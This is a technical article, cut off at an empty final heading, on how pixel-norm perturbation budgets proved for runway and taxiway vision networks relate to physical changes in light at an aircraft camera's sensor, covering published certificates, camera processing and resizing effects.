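# Translating pixel-norm perturbation budgets into physical threats to aircraft cameras

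## Perturbation budgets, certificates and the landing camera

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network's output stays acceptable for every image close enough to a given one. Closeness is usually defined by a limit on how far the pixel values may change, called the perturbation budget. Hazards on an aircraft's approach are instead described in physical terms, such as visibility dropping to a few kilometres, a lamp shining into the lens or fresh paint appearing on the asphalt. Comparing them with a budget requires a model of the camera, the scene and each processing step between the sensor and the network.

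### From a runway image to an aircraft position

Vision-based landing systems use an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. They do not need the ground transmitters of the instrument landing system (ILS) or, directly, satellite navigation. Their estimate can therefore enter the aircraft's sensor-fusion filter as an independent measurement (*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, 2026). *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes them as a backup for when jamming or a fault makes GPS or the ILS unavailable.

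*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common three-stage design from the company Daedalean. First, a neural network draws a box around the runway. A second network then locates key points, typically the four runway corners, in the image cropped to that box. Finally, a geometric solver, which needs no machine learning, computes the aircraft's position from those points. Some systems merge the two networks. Theau and Ducoffe tested a network from the YOLO family of fast object detectors that outputs boxes and corners together, and they kept the corners of the box with the highest confidence score.

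The solver's task is the perspective-n-point problem. The real-world coordinates ξᵢ of the runway corners are on record, and the camera's geometry fixes where each corner would appear in the image for any position p and orientation R of the aircraft. The solver searches for the p and R that bring these predicted image points closest to the points yᵢ that the network reported, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − project(ξᵢ; p, R)‖².

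That makes six unknowns, or three if another instrument supplies the aircraft's attitude, a variant that *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) also treats. Four corners give eight image coordinates, only two more than the full problem has unknowns. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) use this surplus to check for faults. If the network places the far end of the runway 184 m too near, no physically possible pose fits all four corners, and the poor fit triggers a rejection. They acknowledge that the check can miss errors that move all the corners together, because a wrong position may then fit them perfectly.

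Small corner errors can become large position errors. Valentin and colleagues' networks placed corners to within 0.5 to 0.8 pixel on average, but they warn that at low altitude the position solution becomes sensitive to even small errors. On 1,000 runway images, Theau and Ducoffe measured a median position error of about 70 m when they gave a standard solver the true corners, and about 201 m when they gave it the network's corners. Corners can also leave the frame on final approach, and *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) reports that a solver that relies on corners alone may then fail entirely. In the FAA's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), Balduzzi and colleagues avoided this by having the network output line angles and a vanishing point for the runway as a whole. A proof that the corners stay within some tolerance doesn't bound the aircraft's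 position without a separate argument about the solver.

### Perturbations, norms and balls

A perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between a changed image and the original. For example, an image might have four pixels, two of dark asphalt and two of white paint, with 8-bit values 51, 51, 255 and 255. If the changed image has values 53, 50, 253 and 255, the perturbation is +2, −1, −2 and 0 gray levels. One gray level is a single step of an 8-bit image, 1/255 or about 0.0039 of full scale.

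Two norms condense this list into one number:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single pixel value. Here it is 2 gray levels, or 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(4 + 1 + 4 + 0) = 3 gray levels, or 0.0118.

A norm ball is the set of all images whose distance from one image is within a given budget, ε. Which images it contains depends heavily on the norm. If a single pixel darkened by 3 gray levels and the rest stayed the same, the L2 norm would again be 3, but the L-infinity norm would rise from 2 to 3, so an L-infinity budget of 2 gray levels would exclude the image.

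For a uniform change, the gap between the L-infinity and L2 norms widens with image size. In an image of 256 × 256 pixels, a change of one gray level everywhere has an L-infinity norm of 0.0039 and an L2 norm of 256 × 0.0039, or about 1.0. An L2 budget of 1.0 would also allow one pixel to go from black to white while the other 65,535 stay fixed. A budget is therefore close to meaningless without both its norm and its pixel scale. A value of 0.01 is about two and a half gray levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but only a hundredth of a gray level on a scale from 0 to 255.

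### Attacks and certificates

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition for a classifier F: it is ε-locally robust at an image x if F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The $\ell_p$ in the title refers to the family of norms that includes L2 and L-infinity. The paper covers only classifiers because the definition for a network that outputs continuous numbers depends on the application. A landing network mostly outputs continuous numbers, so somebody has to decide which outputs are acceptable. The requirement could be, for example, that no corner moves by more than a pixel, or that the final position error stays within a limit. Theau and Ducoffe chose a position error of at most 1,000 m, which is very loose for an aircraft less than 6 km from the runway.

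An attack searches the ball for an image that makes the output unacceptable. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that budget. A failed search does not prove robustness, because a better search might succeed, so Mangal and colleagues treat the share of test images that survive the best available attacks as an upper bound on true robustness. Even a standard attack can search poorly. For example, when Theau and Ducoffe used a gradient-based attack to find the worst camera roll angle instead of the worst pixel noise, it often did worse than trying angles at random.

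A certificate rules out every failure in the ball, including those no one has thought to look for. The method must be sound, meaning that it never declares an image robust when it isn't. Mangal and colleagues also distinguish complete methods, which always end with a proof or a counterexample, from incomplete ones, which may end with neither. Complete certification of deep networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm runs in polynomial time in the worst case, and complete methods have trouble with networks of modern size.

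Incomplete methods are faster because they approximate. A simple one, interval arithmetic, replaces each pixel value with an interval and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose a pixel value lies between 0.19 and 0.21 and the network subtracts one copy of it from another. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and returns a range from −0.02 to 0.02. This extra width accumulates over many layers, and the final range may include unacceptable outputs that no image in the ball can produce. A failed proof by such a method therefore does not imply that a failure exists. The network's real tolerance lies between the largest certified budget and the smallest successful attack found, which can be far apart.

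Other certifiers add random noise to many copies of an image and draw a statistical conclusion from the outputs, so their guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Every certificate of this sort is local, covering only images close to a given one. Researchers therefore typically report the percentage of test images for which the proof succeeded. That percentage applies to new landing approaches only to the extent that the test images resemble the images captured on them.

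### From light to network input

Budgets usually apply to the network input, which is several steps removed from the light that enters the lens. The lens directs light from each part of the scene to a small group of pixels, with some blur and stray light. Each pixel turns a fraction of the arriving photons into electrons and stores them until the exposure ends. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *EMVA 1288 Overview* compares a pixel to a bucket that can hold only so many electrons, and when all the buckets are full, the picture is white. The photon count also varies randomly between exposures, even when the scene does not change.

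Exposure time determines how much light each pixel collects. Many cameras adjust it automatically. Loretech's *Teledyne FLIR BFS-U3-51S5M-C*, a reseller's specification for one machine-vision camera, lists automatic exposure and gain, with exposure times from 6 microseconds to 30 seconds. The same scene can therefore give different pixel values, and a bright light in one corner may darken the rest of the image.

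The camera then converts the charge to a number and may apply a tone curve, which brightens dark areas relative to light ones. With a typical curve (an exponent of 1/2.2), a surface at 0.2 of full scale becomes about 0.48. The camera then rounds the result. Emergent Vision Technologies offers 8-bit and 12-bit output on a camera with the same type of sensor, and at 8 bits rounding alone can shift a value by up to half a gray level.

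The last step is the crop or resize, and practice varies widely. Valentin and colleagues cut a window of 224 × 224 pixels out of the full image. If the runway is too large to fit, they halve the image's resolution until it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses windows of the same size, drawn at random until one contains the whole runway, as a stand-in for a separate runway finder. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) shrinks whole runway images to 32 × 32 pixels to keep formal verification feasible. When a distant runway fits in a full-resolution window, each network pixel corresponds to one camera pixel. Shrinking an image of 2,448 × 2,048 pixels to 32 × 32 leaves one network pixel for every 4,896 camera pixels, so the same ε represents a very different amount of light.

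### The reference camera

The conversions use a reference camera whose values are illustrative and do not describe any certified aircraft equipment. The camera is monochrome, with 2,448 × 2,048 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 60°. Its focal length is half the image width divided by the tangent of 30°, which is 1,224 / 0.577, or about 2,120 pixels. Each pixel saturates at 10,000 electrons. The output is linear, with no tone curve, and has 8 bits, so one gray level corresponds to about 39 electrons. Sunlit white paint has a value of 1.0, exactly full scale, and asphalt has a value of 0.2, or 2,000 electrons. The aircraft descends at 3°. The resizing step averages the whole image down to 256 × 256 pixels, each covering a block of 9.6 by 8 camera pixels.

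The reference sensor values are close to those of real products. FLIR's *EMVA 1288 Imaging Performance* has a data sheet for each camera, measured to an industry standard. For the Blackfly S BFS-U3-51S5M, which has the same pixel format as the reference camera, FLIR measured a capacity of 10,970 electrons and found that 63.4% of green photons become electrons. At that efficiency, filling a reference pixel would take nearly 16,000 green photons. Another model with the same format holds 11,085 electrons, and a third camera in the series holds 9,476. With the first camera's 3.45-micrometre pixels, the reference focal length corresponds to a lens of about 7.3 mm. FLIR took its readings at the maximum bit depth and with image processing switched off. These conditions suit the assumption of a linear output but are more favourable than the 8-bit images that a network may receive in service.

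The other check is the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset, LARD, which much of the research on runway networks uses. Its first version (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025, *LARD*) has 14,433 training images from 32 runways, all rendered with Google Earth Studio, and a test set of 2,221 rendered images and 103 frames from videos of real landings. The labels are the pixel coordinates of the four runway corners. Rendered images measure 2,448 × 2,648 pixels. Users are meant to crop 300 pixels from both the top and the bottom to remove a watermark, which leaves 2,448 × 2,048 pixels, the format of the reference camera. The second version, by Bougacha and colleagues, has about 110,000 images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels from five sources, including two flight simulators.

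| Property | Reference camera | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 2,448 × 2,048 | Same in FLIR's sheet, and in LARD after cropping |
| Horizontal field of view | 60° | 60° in a sample scenario by Bougacha and colleagues |
| Full scale | 10,000 electrons | 9,476 to 11,085 electrons across the three FLIR cameras |
| Approach angle | 3° | 2.2° to 3.8° in Ducoffe and colleagues' approach cone |
| Network input | 256 × 256, whole image | 224 × 224, cropped, in Valentin and colleagues' system |
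| Paint and asphalt | 1.0 and 0.2 | Assumed |

LARD supports the geometry of the reference camera much better than its photometry. Rendered images have no electron counts or sensor noise, and Ducoffe and colleagues note that Google does not disclose how it processes the underlying satellite pictures. The rendered scenes in both versions also show only good weather. A budget proved on a LARD image can be translated into a change in light only by assuming that a real camera would have produced similar pixel values.

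The whole-image resize loses more detail than a real system's crop would. A runway 45 m wide, seen from 3 km, spans about 32 camera pixels but little more than three network pixels. Lengths along the ground appear even shorter, because a 3° approach foreshortens them by a factor of about 19. At that distance, a painted stripe 30 m long covers roughly one camera pixel of image height.

### Which physical changes fall inside the ball?

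Mangal and colleagues defend norm budgets against two objections. Critics argue that the norm ball is too small, because a real adversary has no reason to keep changes slight, and also too large, because it includes patterns that would require control over every pixel. Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness within a small ball is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Theau and Ducoffe prefer to drop pixel noise and test physical quantities such as roll and contrast directly.

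With the reference camera, turning the aircraft's nose by 0.027° shifts the image sideways by one pixel. At an edge between asphalt and paint, that shift can change a pixel from 0.2 to 1.0, or 204 gray levels. After the image is averaged down to 256 × 256, pixels at the edge of a large white area still change by about 21 levels. A movement that no pilot would notice therefore takes the image far outside an L-infinity ball with a radius of one or two gray levels. The same ball contains countless patterns of faint speckle that no weather or lamp would produce. For sensor noise, haze, added light and paint, we therefore need to know how large the physical change can be before the image leaves a certified ball.

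## Budgets proved so far for runway and taxiway networks

Researchers working with Boeing and Airbus published three sets of robustness proofs for runway and taxiway networks in 2023 and 2024. The budgets, measured in gray levels, differ by a factor of several million. The networks vary in size, input resolution and what counts as an acceptable output, and the researchers chose very different budgets to test.

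### Key points on the runway

The smallest budget comes from a 2023 study by Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*. They analysed a network that Boeing trained to find 16 key points: the four runway corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. The camera images have 4,000 × 3,096 pixels, but the network receives them in grayscale at 112 × 112, so each network pixel covers about 36 by 28 camera pixels.

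The network is a 75-layer U-Net with about 2 million trainable parameters. A U-Net condenses an image into a small set of features and then expands them back to full size. For each key point, the network outputs a heatmap that gives every pixel a score, and the system takes the highest-scoring pixel as the key point's location. Proving an image robust means showing that none of its 16 key points moves, even to a neighbouring pixel, for any image in the ball.

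Kouvaros and colleagues extended a complete verifier called VENUS to handle this network. Most of the network's nonlinear units are ReLUs, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. VENUS first computes bounds to find the units that keep the same behaviour throughout the ball, and treats them as linear. It then picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into one case for each behaviour, and repeats. After a set number of splits, it passes the remaining cases to a mixed-integer solver. The number of cases can double with every split, and this network has about 1.6 million nonlinear elements.

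The tests used 20 randomly selected images, with a three-hour limit per problem. The paper does not state the pixel scale, so the gray levels below are based on an assumed range of 0 to 1, which is the usual one.

| Change | Size | Gray levels | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000026 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| L-infinity ball | 10⁻³ | 0.26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
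| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 0.013 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 0.13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 12.75 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | up to 1.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | up to 12.75 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

A brightness change here adds the same number to every pixel value. A contrast change multiplies every value by the same factor, presumably within 0.5% or 5% of 1, so white pixels change the most.

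The largest L-infinity budget at which all 20 proofs succeeded was 10⁻⁸. This doesn't establish the network's limit, because the next budget tested was 10⁻³, which is 100,000 times larger. Eight images have a counterexample at that budget and the other 12 remain undecided, so none passed. A budget of 10⁻³ is about a quarter of a gray level, which is smaller than the maximum rounding error of an 8-bit camera.

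A counterexample shows that one harmful pattern exists, but not how often a camera would produce it. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they conclude that the network is likely to introduce errors into the pose estimate in service. Their reason is that the counterexamples often look identical to the original image.

Another test allowed only the pixels in small neighbourhoods around the key points to change. With a budget of 0.01, or 2.55 gray levels, all images passed when the neighbourhoods were size 2, and none passed at size 64. If size means the side of a square in pixels, at most 64 of the 12,544 pixels can change at size 2, while a single square of size 64 covers about a third of the image. The proved budget is a million times larger when few pixels can change. The researchers intended this test as a more realistic model of a partly obscured scene,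 but an obscured marking would change by far more than 2.55 gray levels.

### The box around the runway

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA certified a small runway detector, the first network in a two-stage system. It has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and it takes a 256 × 256 pixel colour image and outputs the four coordinates of a box. They tested it on 40 rendered LARD images of a single airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather and from about 0.6 to 2 km away. They describe the network as a toy model.

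The predicted box had to have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true one. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A threshold of 0.5 is loose. A box of the right size just passes if it is a third of its width too far to one side, because the shared area is then two thirds of a box and the total is four thirds.

The proof first uses an existing tool to convert the range of possible pixel values into a range for each box coordinate, then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a loose bound on that IoU because the shared area and the total area depend on the same coordinates. Cohen and colleagues observed that IoU only falls as a coordinate moves away from its true value, so the worst box must have each coordinate at one end of its range. A program can find that box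 exactly by trying the combinations.

| L-infinity budget | Gray levels | Certified, exact IoU step | Certified, interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.10 | 97.2% | 25.0% |
| 0.0006 | 0.15 | 75.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.0008 | 0.20 | 27.8% | 0% |

These gray levels also assume a scale from 0 to 1. Both columns describe the same network and use the same method, CROWN, for the first step. When the researchers replaced CROWN with a faster but looser method, the exact IoU step certified only 8.3% of boxes at 0.0004. A low percentage may therefore reflect a weak proof as much as a fragile network, and Cohen and colleagues report no attacks that would show which is responsible. The sample is also small. The percentages match 35, 27 and 10 images out of 36, which suggests that four of the 40 are missing from the results.

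The certified brightness shifts were about ten times larger. The proof succeeded for 94.4% of boxes at a shift of 0.004, about one gray level, and for 66.7% at 0.008, about two. For contrast changes, it succeeded for 82.5% of boxes at 1% and 38.1% at 3%. The guarantee was weaker when the aircraft was far from the runway, where a brightness shift of half a gray level lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34 on images from one approach.

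Cohen and colleagues then combined their results with those for the Boeing key-point network to estimate what a complete two-stage system could tolerate. Their detector passed on every image at a budget of 0.0002 and the key-point network at 10⁻⁸, so they took the smaller figure for both stages together. They call this combination naive, and it leaves a gap because a box that passes the IoU test may still move by a third of its width, shifting the crop passed to the second network. Even a one-pixel shift can change the values along a painted edge by far more than the second proof allows. The Boeing network also received whole images, not crops. The 10⁻⁸ budget is therefore the most these two proofs could support together. Certifying the whole system would also require a proof that the second network tolerates every crop the first might give it.

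### Objects seen while taxiing

The largest budgets were proved for a much simpler task. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines an Airbus network that labels what an aircraft's camera records on the ground as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. The images came from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years for its autonomous taxi, take-off and landing project. The researchers cropped 224 × 224 pixel windows centred on an object and shrank them to 32 × 32 in grayscale. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs, about 1/200 as many nonlinear units as the Boeing network, and it classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. Airbus does not intend to use it in products in this form.

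A proof only had to show that the label stayed the same. Elboher and colleagues used another complete verifier, Marabou, with a limit of 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image. They report results for the 1,097 correctly classified images whose analysis finished in that time. Individual queries could still end without an answer. The last column below shows how many did, calculated by subtracting the other two results from 1,097.

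| L-infinity budget | Gray levels | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 235 (21.4%) | 325 (29.6%) | 537 (49.0%) |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 14 (1.3%) | 829 (75.6%) | 254 (23.2%) |
| 0.15 | 38.25 | 4 (0.4%) | 1,036 (94.4%) | 57 (5.2%) |
| 0.20 | 51 | 2 (0.2%) | 1,087 (99.1%) | 8 (0.7%) |

At 12.75 gray levels, between 21.4% and 70.4% of these images are truly robust, depending on how many of the undecided cases are robust. The study has no result for smaller budgets such as one or two gray levels, where the share could be much higher. However, a proof for a large ball covers every smaller ball around the same image, so the 235 images also count as certified at one gray level. Similarly, a counterexample in a small ball also lies in every larger ball around the same image. The researchers used these two rules to deduce 59% of their noise and brightness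 results without running the verifier.

These budgets are larger than the Airbus detector's 0.10 gray levels, but that is weak evidence of which network is better, because their inputs and tasks differ. The classifier has 1,024 input values and four possible answers, and its object is always in the middle of the picture. The detector has 196,608 input values and must place a box, and the key-point network must keep 16 locations fixed.

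### Brightness shifts lie inside the ball

All three studies found their networks more tolerant of brightness changes than of perturbations from the full L-infinity ball. The papers' term for these perturbations, "noise" or "white noise", is misleading because random noise is only one of the things the ball contains. For the taxiing classifier, Elboher and colleagues proved 97.8% of images robust to brightness shifts of up to 0.1, against 1.3% for the L-infinity ball of the same size. They call this somewhat reassuring, because outdoor light is hard to predict, while engineers can partly reduce camera noise.

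The order of the two results follows from the definitions, however. If a brightness change adds b to every pixel value, then every entry of the perturbation is b, and the largest change in any pixel is

‖x′ − x‖∞ = |b|.

Every brightness shift of size ε or less is therefore inside the L-infinity ball of radius ε. A network that gives the right answer throughout the ball must also give it for all of these shifts, so no network can be less robust to brightness than to "noise" of equal size. Clipping at black and white doesn't change this, because it can only make the shift smaller.

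Changes in contrast follow a similar rule. Elboher and colleagues stretched or compressed pixel values around a fixed mean of 0.2585, using x′ = 0.2585 + c(x − 0.2585). Each pixel then changes by |c − 1| times its distance from the mean, which is at most 0.74. Varying c by 10% therefore changes no pixel by more than about 19 gray levels. At 10%, the network passed verification on 96.3% of the 1,145 images it had classified correctly, and at 50% it passed on 73.3%.

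The tests do measure the size of the gap. An L-infinity ball around a 32 × 32 image is a cube with 1,024 dimensions, and uniform brightness shifts form a single line through it. In one combined test, Elboher and colleagues allowed each pixel to vary independently by up to 0.05 and the whole image to brighten or darken by up to 0.1, so no pixel could change by more than 0.15. They proved this set safe for 194 images, but only four passed with the full ball of radius 0.15. A network with a small certified L-infinity budget may therefore still tolerate a large change in light if every pixel shares most of it.

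### Results since 2024

More recent work on aircraft images has mostly moved away from pixel-norm budgets. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which has Boeing co-authors, criticises the Boeing runway proofs as limited to very slight perturbations. It argues that independent changes to each pixel describe lighting, weather and motion blur poorly. Instead, it starts from an ordinary image and a few altered versions of it, and certifies the network for every blend of them.

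In March 2026, Luo and Liu refined this method in *From Decoupled to Coupled*. Their network estimates the pose of a parked airplane seen from outside, so the test involves no runway or landing approach. The network locates 23 points on the airplane in a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. The earlier method gave each point its own error limit, whereas Luo and Liu limit the errors of all 23 together, according to their joint effect on the pose. With a tolerance of 10° in rotation, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third, they certified 198 of 200 images for brightness shifts of up to two gray levels, compared with 109 for the earlier method.

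The result depends heavily on the tolerance. At a fifth of the full tolerance, Luo and Liu certified 63.7% of eligible images for the same shift. At a tenth, they certified only 7.2%, although random sampling found no failure in 88.6%. They attribute this gap mainly to overestimates in the proof. They also certified blends with pictures that had a person or vehicle pasted over part of the airplane. At the full tolerance, the success rate was 95.4% with one such picture and 51.6% with four. These proofs apply only to the objects and positions Luo and Liu chose.

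Luo and Liu's budget of two gray levels is for a uniform brightness shift. They did not test an L-infinity ball, which on their input would have 12,288 dimensions, so their budget is not as big an improvement on the runway studies as it looks.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (May 2026), a collaboration between Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, certifies a runway classifier against camera movements. For a camera rotation, the method computes how each pixel value depends on the angle, bounds that curve above and below with straight-line segments, and passes the bounds to a verifier. The result is a range of camera angles rather than an ε. The paper argues that a norm ball large enough to contain the images from the rotated camera would include so many others that the proof would usually fail.

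No larger L-infinity budget seems to have been published for a runway or taxiway network since 2024. But the published figures are dated, and newer verifiers might prove more about the same networks. In the Airbus detector study, improving only the IoU calculation raised the certified share at one budget from 25.0% to 97.2%.

### Budgets customary in image classification

The standard budgets in research on image classifiers are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, and 0.5 and 36/255 in the L2 norm. All three became customary on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The use of 8/255 spread after Aleksander Madry's group at MIT used it in 2017 to train networks to resist attacks. Rankings of networks under attack often use the L2 budget of 0.5, and work on certificates often uses 36/255. These budgets let researchers compare methods under equal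 conditions, but none derives from a camera or a physical hazard.

The largest uniform change an L2 budget allows is the budget divided by the square root of the number of input values, so the same budget allows a smaller change on a larger image. The table gives this change for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and for an image from the reference camera, which has 65,536.

| Budget | In gray levels | Even change per value, CIFAR-10 | Even change per value, reference camera |
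|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| L2 0.5 | 127.5 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| L2 36/255 | 36 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

Of the three aircraft studies, only the one on the taxiing classifier has proofs for budgets above 8/255, and that classifier's input has the same 32 × 32 format as CIFAR-10. The runway detector's budget of 0.0006, at which three quarters of the boxes passed, is about 50 times smaller than 8/255, and the key-point network's budget of 10⁻⁸ is about 3 million times smaller.

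Nobody appears to have published a dedicated L2 certificate for a runway network, but the L-infinity proofs imply a weak one. No pixel can change by more than the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, so a proof for an L-infinity radius also holds for the same L2 radius. The 235 taxiing images proved at 0.05 therefore have an L2 certificate of at least 12.75 gray levels, about a third of the customary 36. For the runway detector, the L2 budget derived this way is only 0.10 to 0.20 gray levels for the entire image, far too little to be useful.

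A more direct method is to limit a network's sensitivity when building it. A network is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm if its output never changes by more than L times the L2 size of the input change. The network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network built from 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz. In such a classifier, a perturbation can change the difference between two class scores by at most √2 times its L2 size. If the top class leads by 0.2, the label cannot change within an L2 radius of 0.2/√2, or 0.141, which is about 36/255.

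*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to an object detector and tested it on LARD runway images, among others. They report better resistance to attacks with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but they offer no certificate and describe certified defences for object detectors as still at an early stage. Their constraint covers the scores that classify objects but not the part of the network that places the box, so even a proof based on those scores would not bound the runway's position in the image.

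## Tracing a budget from the network input back to the sensor

To find out what a budget on the network input allows at the sensor, we have to work backwards through the camera's processing steps.

### The procedure

1. Find the pixel scale. If a paper doesn't state it, the code that loads the images usually settles the question.

2. Undo any normalisation. Many networks receive (x − μ)/s instead of the pixel value x, where μ and s are fixed numbers taken from the training images. The μ cancels when one image is subtracted from another, so a budget on the normalised values only has to be multiplied by s. With s = 0.25, a budget of 0.05 becomes 0.0125, or about 3.2 gray levels. Colour images often have a different s for each channel, and the smallest one gives a budget that is safe for all of them.

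3. Identify the crop and resize. This includes the order of the two, how many camera pixels contribute to each network pixel, and whether the software rounds the result.

4. Account for compression. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block to frequencies and rounds them, so a change in one pixel can alter all 64. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, point out that even the highest quality setting loses information. The error figures they give for small photographs of faces correspond to a typical error of up to 2.9 gray levels per pixel. A certificate doesn't carry back through this step unless someone also proves how far apart two compressed images can be.

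5. Undo the tone curve. The reference camera has none, so one gray level is 39 electrons everywhere. With the typical exponent of 1/2.2, it would be about 36 electrons on asphalt and 86 on white paint, but only 10 on a surface at 0.02 of full scale.

6. Allow for clipping. A change in light that would fit the budget without clipping also fits with it, but the reverse doesn't hold. White paint in the reference scene is already at full scale, and its pixels stay at 1.0 however much light is added.

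7. Allow for exposure control. Suppose a bright light raises the average signal by 10% and the camera shortens the exposure to compensate. Everything the light doesn't reach then darkens by 9%, which is 4.6 gray levels for asphalt and 23 for white paint. A budget converts to a fixed number of electrons only if the exposure stays fixed.

For the reference camera at a fixed exposure, the budget of 0.0125 from step 2 comes to 125 electrons per pixel. That is the largest change allowed if every pixel changes at once. Isolated pixels may change by more, because of the averaging in step 3.

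### What averaging does to a budget

Suppose each network pixel yⱼ is the mean of m camera pixels:

yⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ xᵢ.

When each network input pixel is the mean of a block of m camera pixels, it can't change by more than ε if none of those camera pixels does. An L-infinity certificate for ε at the network input therefore covers every sensor change within ε. It also covers some larger changes, since a single camera pixel in a block can change by up to mε if the others stay the same.

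For the L2 norm, we can use the fact that the square of a mean is never more than the mean of the squares. With Δ for the change in a value, this gives (Δyⱼ)² ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ (Δxᵢ)² for each block. Adding up the blocks and taking the square root gives

‖Δy‖₂ ≤ ‖Δx‖₂ / √m.

An L2 certificate with radius r at the network input therefore covers every sensor change with an L2 norm up to r√m, where m is the number of sensor pixels averaged into each network pixel. With 2 × 2 averaging, m is 4 and the certified radius doubles. A factor larger than √m would be unsafe, because a uniform change reaches this limit exactly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a case of this rule for certifiers that add random noise.

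Independent noise shrinks faster. If each of N camera pixels has noise with standard deviation σ, the L2 norm of the noise is about σ√N. Averaging reduces the standard deviation to σ/√m and the number of pixels to N/m, so the new norm is

(σ/√m) × √(N/m) = σ√N / m.

Averaging reduces the norm of random noise by a factor of m, while the certified radius at the sensor grows only by a factor of √m. It therefore allows a larger perturbation at the sensor when the perturbation is random noise than when all the pixels share the same change.

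The reference camera has 2,448 × 2,048 pixels and the network input has 256 × 256, so m is 76.5. Its blocks are about 9.6 pixels wide, so neighboring blocks split some edge pixels, but the L2 rule still holds because each camera pixel's shares add up to 1/m. In the Boeing pipeline, which reduces 4,000 × 3,096 pixels to 112 × 112, m is about 987.

| Network input | Camera pixels averaged (m) | √m | L2 radius of 0.5 at the sensor |
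|---|---|---|---|
| Crop at full resolution | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Resize that reads four pixels | at most 4 | at most 2 | at most 1.0 |
| Reference camera, full averaging | 76.5 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| Boeing pipeline, full averaging | 987 | 31.4 | 15.7 |

The larger radii don't mean that a network tolerates more haze or glare. A radius of 4.4 spread evenly over the reference camera's five million pixels changes each pixel by half a gray level, as does a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over the network input. The last row is hypothetical because nobody has published an L2 certificate for the Boeing network. Under full averaging, that network's proved L-infinity budget of 10⁻⁸ would allow one camera pixel per block to change by about 10⁻⁵, or 0.0025 gray levels.

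### Resizing methods that average fewer pixels

Many common resizing functions don't average the whole block. Bilinear interpolation, a standard method, computes each new pixel from the four source pixels nearest to its centre. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) explains that it uses four however much the image shrinks. On the reference camera, such a resize would use only about 5% of the camera's pixels. The L2 radius of 0.5 would become at most 1.0 at the sensor, when the four pixels have equal weight.

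Whether this happens depends on the software. Parmar and colleagues found that the Python library PIL widens its filter to match the reduction, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default. This widening, usually called antialiasing, is still often off. For example, *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image libraries, runs its bilinear crop-and-resize tests without it. Kouvaros and colleagues call the Boeing downsampling "standard" without naming a method, so 987 is an upper limit for that pipeline.

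Bicubic resizing, which Parmar and colleagues recommend, gives some pixels negative weights to keep edges sharp, so a change within ε at the sensor can exceed ε at the network input. In a common version that calculates each output pixel from 4 × 4 input pixels, a change of ε can grow to 1.56ε.

The choice of resizing library can also change an image by more than a certified budget. When Parmar and colleagues shrank photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels across, PyTorch's bilinear result differed from PIL's bicubic one by about 3.3 gray levels per pixel (converted from their signal-to-noise figure). The Airbus runway detector's proofs cover perturbations only up to 0.2 gray levels. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shows an extreme case in which one library turned a synthetic 6 × 6 image entirely black and another turned it entirely white, although both used nearest-neighbour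 resizing. Engineers who replace the resizing library after certification therefore need to repeat the proofs on the new images.

### Budgets smaller than one gray level

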